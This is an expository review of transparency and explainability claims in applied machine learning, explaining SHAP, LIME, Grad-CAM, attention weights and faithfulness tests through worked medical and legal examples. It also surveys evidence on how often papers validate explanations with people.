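# Transparency claims in applied machine learning research: medicine, law and autonomous driving

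## What a transparency claim says and what evidence it needs

In machine learning, developers fit a mathematical model to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In medicine, a model may estimate from a scan whether a lump is cancer; in law, it may predict whether a defendant will offend again; and in driving, it may steer the car. Many of the most accurate models are called black boxes because they combine their inputs through millions of adjustable numbers, and not even their developers can follow the calculation in a meaningful way. Doctors, judges and safety engineers have to answer for what they do with a model's output, so researchers in these fields often claim that their system is transparent, interpretable or explainable.

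A transparency claim is a statement, in a paper or a product document, that people can see or understand how a system reaches its outputs. Words such as "transparent" and "interpretable" have no settled meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticised researchers for declaring their models interpretable without defining the term. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies and found the same problem. Some researchers called a system transparent because the model was simple. Others used the word for a deep neural network, a typical black box, because they had drawn a heat map (coloured regions over the picture) to go with its output. Evidence that supports one of these claims does not support the other.

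### Four things that go by the name of transparency

One meaning of transparency is open reporting, in which researchers publish their data, code and design choices so that an outsider can rerun the work. In the cancer imaging review, only 65 of the 371 studies shared code. Open reporting matters for checking results, but someone could have all of a neural network's code and parameters and still not know why it flagged a particular patient.

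Another transparency claim is that a model is inherently interpretable, meaning that people can read it directly, as they can a short scoring rule or a small decision tree. Lipton's strict test is whether a person could work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. Size matters more for this than the type of model, because a deep decision tree or a formula with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can mislead. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the formula also includes old age. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives some words more weight than others. Researchers read these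 weights as a record of the model's reasoning until later studies cast doubt on that.

When nobody can interpret a model directly, researchers often use a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, or a generated rationale, which gives a reason in words. SHAP and LIME are the common attribution methods, and heat maps show attributions for images. Because the explanation comes from software separate from the model, it can misrepresent the model.

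The last meaning is that a user actually understands the model, which is a fact about the user. Someone who understands a model can, for instance, predict what it will do with a new case or notice when it has gone wrong. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) compares an explanation to a signal, whose sender has to confirm that somebody received it and understood it correctly. Asking users whether they understood is a weak check. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns of an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand a model's logic when they do not.

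### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

A doctor can find a stated reason sensible even when the model's score does not depend on it, as an invented example shows. A hospital trains a model to estimate which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. In the training records, the frailest patients were on Ward 4, and the model's score depends almost entirely on the ward number. A second program, trained on sentences written by doctors, prints a reason beside each score. One patient scores 80 per cent, and the printed reason is "poor kidney function and two earlier admissions". The doctor finds this sensible because both facts are in the record and are real risk factors. When a technician sets the kidney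 result to normal and deletes the earlier admissions, the score stays at 80 per cent. The technician then changes the ward number, and the score drops to 15 per cent.

The explanation was convincing but false. If the hospital moves its frail patients to another ward, the scores will be wrong, but the printed reasons will look as good as before. The reason in a faithful explanation would have been "Ward 4". The doctor would have thought this absurd, but it would have been the most useful information on the screen because it would have shown that the scores depended on the ward.

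Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation beside it, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Since the faithfulness of the explanation then has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They also argue that people who rate explanations can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself.

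No single test can establish that an explanation is faithful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers have proposed several faithfulness tests for heat maps, each capturing a different aspect, and that a method can pass one and fail another. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses information. They prefer to judge how faithful an explanation is for a stated model, task or kind of input. The claim "our explanations are faithful" means little until the researchers name the test and the range of cases. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that utility, meaning whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do, needs its own evaluation.

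### The chain of claims in an applied paper

Applied papers often argue, though seldom explicitly, that a model is explainable because they ran an explanation method on it, that users will trust it because it is explainable, and that it is fit for use because users will trust it. Each of these three inferences is a separate empirical claim.

Researchers can easily show that the method ran by naming it, giving its version and settings, and sharing the code. The settings are worth reporting because two runs of the same attribution method on the same model and data can produce different lists of important factors, as Martens and colleagues illustrate with a credit-scoring example.

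To support the claim that a model is explainable, researchers have to define the term, test whether the explanations are faithful for the model and data in question, and show that the intended readers interpret them correctly. Suh and colleagues found that some researchers offered arguments in place of evidence about readers. Some argued that the model was explainable by design, others that it had learned from data supplied by humans, and others treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or in plain language. Fotopoulos found that the few cancer imaging studies that put numbers on explanation quality mostly used scores such as the area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates, say, malignant from benign tumours. Such scores measure the quality of the model's predictions, not of its explanations.

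The assumption that explainability leads to trust is called the explainability-trust hypothesis. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), many studies assume it, although experiments have given mixed results. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.20 squared).

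Even a stronger correlation would not support the argument, because trust can be misplaced. In the medical user study reported in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), when the model was wrong, participants tended to become more confident in it as it gave more explanation. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust and insist on specifying what the user is trusting the system to do. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance. An explanation that shows which kinds of case the model tends to get right would give users good reason to rely on it in those cases, without changing its accuracy. This step therefore needs evidence that measures reliance on right and wrong outputs separately. A trust questionnaire would count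 an explanation as a failure if it exposed a fault and made the user trust the model less, even though the explanation had worked as it should.

Showing that an explanation is fit for use requires trials in which the intended users do the intended task with and without it. Understanding a model may also reveal that the model is unfit for use. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

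People accept some systems without an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which works without human intervention. They argue that explanation is unnecessary when errors have no serious consequences, or when study and real use have validated a system well enough for people to trust it.

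### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted the possible tests of an explanation into three levels.

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researchers count whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation from a human colleague would have helped.
- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. Participants might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would flip it. Such experiments are cheaper and allow larger samples, and they suit general questions, such as which format people can follow under time pressure.
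- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy, for example the number of rules in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

They argue that a paper's claim should match its evaluation. A paper on a faster algorithm for finding short rule lists can use the number of rules as evidence, but a paper claiming that radiologists will catch the model's mistakes needs to test that with radiologists.

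Results from simpler evaluations do not necessarily hold in more realistic ones. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on simplified tasks and on participants' own ratings. Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat qualities such as brevity or stability as hypotheses that researchers have to check against human performance on each task. Practice is often less rigorous. Among the papers that did involve people, Suh and colleagues found many that recruited college students, although the field's intended users include pilots and doctors. Some had panels of two or three experts, and many of the evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they found the method explainable.

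An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model less when they see punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on any output. A paper that claims its explanations are both useful and faithful therefore needs to test for each.

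### Who receives the explanation

A clinician at the bedside may have a minute to decide whether to act on a model's output. The patient wants the reason for a treatment in ordinary words. A hospital ethicist, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, may want to know only whether the decisions are ethical.

In court, a judge must decide how much weight to give a risk score, a lawyer looks for grounds to challenge it, and a litigant may want to know why a similar case was decided differently. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases were decided differently. A list of main factors might be enough for the judge without answering the litigant's question.

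A passenger in an autonomous car wants to know why it has just braked. An engineer may want a list of the sensor readings that would send it ten centimetres off the road. A crash investigator, who has weeks rather than seconds, needs to know what led to one particular manoeuvre. An unfaithful explanation might calm the passenger, but it would mislead the investigator about the cause.

A test with one of these groups is a poor guide to the others, since they differ in expertise, in available time and in what they are trying to find out. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) reports that lay people's trust tended to go with how faithful the explanations were, while domain experts' trust went with how well the explanations agreed with what they already knew. On that finding, expert approval partly measures agreement with experts. The doctor in the Ward 4 case, for example, would have approved the printed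 reason without hesitation. Martens and colleagues also observe that the formal detail auditors and regulators may demand can conflict with the simplicity end users want, so one format cannot easily serve everyone.

### What counts as an overclaim

An overclaim is a transparency claim stronger than the evidence presented for it. The term implies nothing about the authors' motives, and later testing may show that the claim is true.

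Ordinary habits are enough to produce the gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53 per cent had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47 per cent because it was popular, and 29 per cent because rigorous research supported it. About 44 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. The sample is small, but the answers don't suggest an intent to deceive. Lipton similarly noted that developers who tune explanations to please their users may produce misleading but plausible ones, "deliberately or not".

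Whether a sentence overclaims often depends on its verb. "We computed SHAP values for each prediction" needs only the code and settings as evidence. "The model relies mainly on kidney function" needs a faithfulness test. "Clinicians can see why the model flags a patient" needs both that test and a study with clinicians.

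## What common explanation methods compute and how they fail when tested

When a paper reports that its model "relies mainly on kidney function", it usually bases that claim on the output of a standard explanation method. SHAP and LIME assign a number to each input, Grad-CAM draws a heat map, and language models produce attention weights and written reasons. Each output has a definite meaning, but it is often narrower than readers assume.

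### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP takes a trained model, the case to explain and a set of background cases, such as the patients in the training data. It returns one number for each input variable. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline, its average output over the background cases.

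To divide up that difference, SHAP borrows a rule from game theory that Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine revealing a patient's values one at a time. With nothing revealed, the expected output is the baseline. Each new value moves the expected output up or down, and the size of the move can depend on which values came before. An input's Shapley value is its average move over every possible order:

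φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are available, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when the value of i is added.

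Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only this rule has three properties. The numbers sum to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. This result settles how to divide v among the inputs but leaves open what v should be. Most models cannot run with a blank field, so the software has to fill in the inputs outside S, and there are two standard ways to do it:

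- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The software keeps the patient's own values for the inputs in S and fills in the rest from background patients, whether or not the combination ever occurs.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The software averages the model's output over patients who share this patient's values for the inputs in S.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which turns it into the interventional version. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and blood results from the same patient seldom are.

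### A worked example with lactate

Suppose a hospital model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating using only lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood in severe illness. The model gives 10 per cent if lactate is normal and 40 per cent if it is high. The record also includes a second blood marker, which the model ignores. In this hospital's data, the second marker is high exactly when lactate is high, and half of the patients have both high. The baseline, which is the average prediction, is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 per cent. For a patient with both results high, the model gives 40 per cent, so SHAP divides the difference of 15 percentage points between the two markers.

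| Values revealed | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| Lactate only | 40 | 40 |
| Marker only | 25 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

The variants differ only when the marker is considered alone. The interventional calculation keeps the marker high and draws lactate from the whole patient population, which gives 25. The conditional calculation averages over patients whose marker is high. All of them have high lactate, so it gives 40.

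With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each counts for half. The interventional values are:

- lactate: ½ (40 − 25) + ½ (40 − 25) = 15
- marker: ½ (25 − 25) + ½ (40 − 40) = 0

The conditional values are:

- lactate: ½ (40 − 25) + ½ (40 − 40) = 7.5
- marker: ½ (40 − 25) + ½ (40 − 40) = 7.5

The model does not use the marker, so a laboratory error in the marker would not distort the score, but a clinician who sees 7.5 points beside it might conclude otherwise. Anyone who knew only the marker could still predict this model's score exactly. If the clinician instead sees 15 and 0, they might wrongly conclude that the marker has no bearing on risk.

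Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through an example with the same structure and concluded that the conditional version is wrong for explaining a model, because it can assign importance to an input the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Because body mass index is correlated with these inputs, the conditional version assigned it importance even though the model did not use it.

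Chen and colleagues nevertheless defend both variants, for different purposes. In a loan model, they took the inputs that SHAP ranked highest for each applicant and set them to average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to an applicant who wants a different answer from the same model. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit across genes that vary together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes both variants. The conditional variant needs an additional model of how the inputs are related, and the interventional variant runs the model on combinations unlike its training data. In the lactate example,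 those combinations include patients with a high marker and normal lactate, who do not exist. That does no harm here because the model ignores the marker, but a model that used both results would produce outputs for impossible patients.

SHAP values describe how a model produces its score, but they are easily misread as causal effects in patients. "Lactate: +15" may seem to mean that lowering lactate would take 15 points off the patient's risk. Entering a normal lactate value into the model would lower the score by 30 points, from 40 to 10. Treatment that lowers lactate may not reduce the patient's risk in the same way, since high lactate may be a sign of the illness rather than a cause of it. Janzing and colleagues use causal language only for the step from the program's inputs to its output, and they explicitly set aside causes outside the computer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) likewise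 notes that "interventional" SHAP ignores causal relations between the features in the real world. According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely. A SHAP value alone therefore does not justify calling lactate a "driver of deterioration" in patients.

### LIME

LIME explains one case by building a simple imitation of the model around it. As Lundberg and Lee describe the method, it first breaks the case into pieces that it can switch on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes many variants with different pieces switched off, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that are close to the original. Then it fits a linear formula g to the model's outputs by minimising

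L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how far the formula's outputs are from those of the model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. The user sees the coefficients of the formula.

For the lactate patient, LIME can create four variants if "off" means a normal result. The model gives 40 per cent for the two with high lactate and 10 per cent for the two with normal lactate. The formula 10 + 30 × lactate + 0 × marker fits all four exactly, so without a penalty LIME gives lactate a coefficient of 30. Interventional SHAP gave it 15. Both numbers are correct, because LIME compares the patient with someone whose lactate is normal and SHAP compares the patient with the average. A screen would show them as two bars of different lengths with the same label.

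A coefficient also depends on the neighbourhood in which LIME fitted the formula. Suppose a model's score jumps when blood pressure drops below 90, and a patient's blood pressure is 95. If nearly all the weight falls on variants above 90, blood pressure will appear irrelevant. With a wider neighbourhood, it may appear to be the most important input. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME chooses its weighting and penalty heuristically. They also derived the weighting that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values, so part of the difference between the two methods is the choice of weighting.

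LIME coefficients do not show how the model treats other patients, and they have no more causal meaning than SHAP values. A paper that reports them needs to state what "off" meant for a feature and how wide the neighbourhood was.

### Grad-CAM heat maps

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image in many layers. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the score for one diagnosis and calculates how sensitive it is to each grid. It averages that sensitivity over the grid's cells to get a weight αₖ, and then combines the grids:

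heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

The software enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image and overlays it in colour. The map is much coarser than the image. In the mammography study *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), the map's cells were about six millimetres wide, so the edge of a coloured region is not a reliable guide to the edge of a tumour.

*Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, a paper on classifying chest X-rays, describes the heat map as highlighting areas "relevant to detection of the output class". This is fair if readers remember that the map shows which areas influenced the output, not which feature there influenced it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, notes that some models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on the chest drains that doctors insert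 to treat it. A heat map highlighting the affected side of the chest would look right whether the model had detected the collapsed lung or the drain.

Readers may also take the map as a second opinion on the diagnosis. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, explain why it cannot be one in a common type of network. These networks average each grid over the image and add up the averages with fixed weights to get the score. Averaging and adding can be done in either order:

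score = b + Σₖ wₖ mean(Aₖ) = b + mean(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

The expression inside the last bracket is the heat map before the software removes negative values. The score is the average of that map plus the constant b, so a strong map shown beside a high score repeats the same information.

### Attention weights

Language models and many recent image models contain attention layers. For each word in a text, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers), one from every word in the text. The weights in this average are called attention weights. They are never negative and add up to 1, which makes them easy to display as shades of colour over a medical note or a court judgment.

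A word can have a large attention weight and little influence on the output. Suppose a layer gives the word "patient" a weight of 0.8 and "sepsis" a weight of 0.2. If the vector for "patient" adds nothing to the risk score and the vector for "sepsis" adds 5, the contributions are 0.8 × 0 = 0 and 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the word highlighted most brightly on the screen contributes nothing. If two words have identical vectors, moving all the weight from one to the other would not change the layer's output.

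In later layers, the word labels on an attention map become unreliable because the vector at the position of "patient", for example, already contains information from the surrounding words. A weight on that position is therefore not a weight on that word alone. A large model also has many layers with several sets of weights in each, and whoever makes the figure chooses which to show. An attention map shows only one intermediate step, so to show that a highlighted word mattered, researchers have to change the word and see what happens to the output.

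### Heat maps that survive a scrambled model

An explanation that describes what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heat maps at each stage. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce crisp, detailed pictures, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

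In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, which removed any real relationship between image and label, and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

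The researchers also found that judging maps by eye can be misleading. With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began.

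*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images and the task, so a method that fails one such test may pass another. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on composite pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing does not show that a method is reliable in other respects. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, randomising just the final part of the network made the Grad-CAM maps unrecognisable (correlations of 0.03 and −0.13 with the originals). The maps clearly depended on what the models had learned, but they did poorly on the study's other tests.

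### Heat maps against radiologists

In a 2022 study, researchers compared how well seven heat-map methods and radiologists located ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. All seven methods did significantly worse than the benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its hit rate (how often the hottest point fell inside the reference outline) was on average 29 per cent lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The network was excellent at detecting tubes and other devices in the chest, but the hottest point landed on the device only 36 per cent of the time.

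Chapagai and colleagues used that radiologist benchmark in November 2026 with two newly trained models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (an image model built from attention layers). On 520 findings, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 58 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 38 per cent for the transformer, compared with 89 per cent for the radiologists. The rate varied widely. For the convolutional network, it was 96 per cent for enlarged hearts in one American data set and 5 per cent for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays from Hanoi. An enlarged heart fills much of the image, so even a crude map is likely to hit it.

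Some results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM hit the lesion in 91 per cent of 912 CT images. Most of the misses involved very small or faint nodules. Success at one task on one data set is a poor guide to success on another. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also found that larger models did not reliably produce better explanations in tests that included chest X-rays.

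The results of a review also depend on which maps researchers choose. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and found that 95 per cent completely or partly matched the expected abnormality. The paper warns that the maps give only a coarse location. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly. The review therefore measured how plausible the maps looked when the model was right, which provides little evidence of whether a doctor could use a map to catch a mistake.

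Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the explanation was concentrated on the chest and checked whether this distinguished correct flags from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps scored 0.48 at the training hospital, while the model's confidence scored 0.65. Adding the map to a detector that already used confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011.

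The relation between maps and errors also changed direction between hospitals. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors. In Hanoi, they were associated with fewer. As a result, an error detector tuned at the training hospital performed worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. This weakens the common claim that a heat map lets clinicians see when the model is wrong. It does not prove that the maps were unfaithful, because a model can make a mistake while using the right part of the picture.

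A map that misses the lesion may still be faithful to what the model used. Jaheen examined 1,345 mammogram views with cancer and found that the Grad-CAM peak hit the lesion in 44 per cent of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, and in 58 per cent of others. A large part of the gap arose because dense breasts more often had clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank from 14 to about 8 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests.

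Jaheen then replaced each lesion with imitation surrounding tissue and compared the drop in cancer score with the drop from doing the same elsewhere in the breast. The score fell less in dense breasts, so the classifiers were relying less on the tumour there. Some of the misplaced peaks may therefore have correctly marked the tissue the classifiers were using. Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines cannot show whether a misplaced peak is an error in the map or in the classifier.

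### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They counted explanations as conflicting when the methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the score. They did not count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods were not comparable.

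The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. One data set recorded seven factors for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, had rated the defendant high risk. Feature agreement on the top five factors was fairly high, but it could not fall below 0.6 because any two lists of five drawn from the same seven share at least three. Rankings of all seven factors were more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for a number of defendants, so factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

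On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Chapagai and colleagues also found that explanation methods disagreed on their chest X-ray models, and which method differed from the others depended on the model. They compared how strongly each method concentrated on the chest from case to case. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME matched neither of them well. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

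Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against picking whichever explanation matches their intuition, since that defeats the purpose of checking the model.

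Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually a badly posed question, because each rests on different assumptions about what a missing input means or what the case should be compared with. That is right for the lactate patient, where 15 and 30 are both correct. Other questions have definite answers, such as whether changing the marker changes the score, and a claim that the model "uses" the marker can be wrong. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove much either, because both may fill in missing inputs in the same unrealistic way and share the same error.

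### Deleting the evidence

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove what the explanation highlights and run the model again. Researchers often use a pair of measures for this. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its prediction on the full input x, let r be the highlighted part, and let x∖r be what remains without it. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

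If the explanation has identified what mattered, removing the highlighted part should make the probability fall sharply, so comprehensiveness should be high. The highlighted part alone should be enough to reproduce the prediction, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero.

Suppose a model gives a claimant a 90 per cent probability of winning, and the explanation highlights two sentences from the facts of the case. The probability is 40 per cent if those sentences are deleted and 85 per cent if they are the only input. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good results. If a later paragraph that is not highlighted repeats the decisive fact, deleting the two sentences might lower the probability only to 88 per cent. Sufficiency would still be 0.05, but comprehensiveness would be 0.02, because the highlighted sentences contain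 enough evidence for the prediction but not all of it. A paper that reports only one of the measures can miss this kind of fault.

The main objection is that deletion creates unnatural inputs. An X-ray with a black square, or a judgment that breaks off in mid-argument, is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the input is strange rather than because evidence is missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which draws on a case study of breast MRI, notes that filling the gap with a fixed value can distort the scores for this reason. The same objection applies to LIME and interventional SHAP, which also run the model on artificial combinations of features.

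Researchers can reduce the problem of unnatural inputs in several ways. They can fill the deleted region with something more natural, such as values blended from neighbouring pixels. In vision transformers they can block attention to the region, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends and says is not yet common in medical imaging. They can also delete the highlighted parts from all the images and retrain the model from scratch. When researchers did this, several attribution methods were barely better than a random ranking of the pixels. Retraining avoids the unnatural inputs, but it produces a new model, which may have learned to use different evidence from the original.

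Jaheen used the neighbouring-pixel approach on the mammograms. The test removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the breast image, starting with either the pixels that the map marked as most important or those it marked as least important. In 94 to 99 per cent of views, the cancer score fell further when the most important pixels were removed first, so nearly all the maps carried some information about what the classifier used. Yet the Grad-CAM peaks missed about half of the tumours. A paper could therefore truthfully report that its heat maps passed a faithfulness test and still mislead readers into thinking that the maps pointed at the cancer.

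### Written reasons

A language model writes a rationale one token at a time, choosing each token based on the input and the text so far. It can produce a fluent medical or legal argument this way without any step that checks the argument against the computation behind the answer. The rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first, because the model then takes it as input. Even then, the answer may depend on something the rationale leaves out.

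*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says that the step-by-step reasons given by models that handle both images and text, such as GPT-4 and Med-Gemini, create an "appearance of transparency". These reasons may describe a believable route to the diagnosis without showing how the model reached it. The review recommends that researchers assess separately whether a rationale is clinically useful, factually accurate, grounded in the input, and faithful to the process behind the prediction. The reason printed for the Ward 4 patient was accurate and grounded in the record but not faithful to that process.

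The review offers these as criteria and does not estimate how often medical rationales are unfaithful. Researchers can test a particular model by deleting the facts that the rationale cites, as the technician did in the Ward 4 example. They can also run the same scan with and without a cue that should not matter, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If adding the note often changes the diagnosis to pneumonia, but the rationale mentions only shadows in the lung, the rationale has omitted a cause of the diagnosis. A rationale that mentions the note passes the test for that cue but may still omit others that researchers did not test.

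## How often papers test the explanations they offer

Several research teams have counted how often authors test the explanations they present. Their main figures range from 0.7 per cent to about half. Much of this gap arises because the teams selected papers differently and counted different things as a test.

### From 18,254 papers to 128

Suh and colleagues tried to cover every field. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to build two searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers that includes preprints (papers posted before peer review). The first search found papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", short for explainable AI, or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding review articles, workshop papers and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers.

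The second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", which left 253. Three people scored each paper, giving it a 1 if it tested its explanation method on people and a 0 if not. A paper that only compared explanations with labels people had supplied earlier got a 0. The scorers set aside 16 papers as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had a human study and 109 did not.

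The 0.7 per cent in the paper's headline comes from dividing 128 by 18,254. It is not a good estimate of how often explainability papers include a human study, because it counts the 18,001 papers that nobody read as having none. Dividing 128 by 237 gives 54 per cent, but this is probably far above the average for the field because it uses only papers whose abstracts contain user-testing terms.

The search certainly missed some human studies. Its list of phrases does not include "user study", a common name for such an experiment, and it would also pass over an abstract that said "we asked twelve radiologists". If r is the share of the unread papers that had a human study, the true share is:

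share = (128 + r × 18,001) / 18,254

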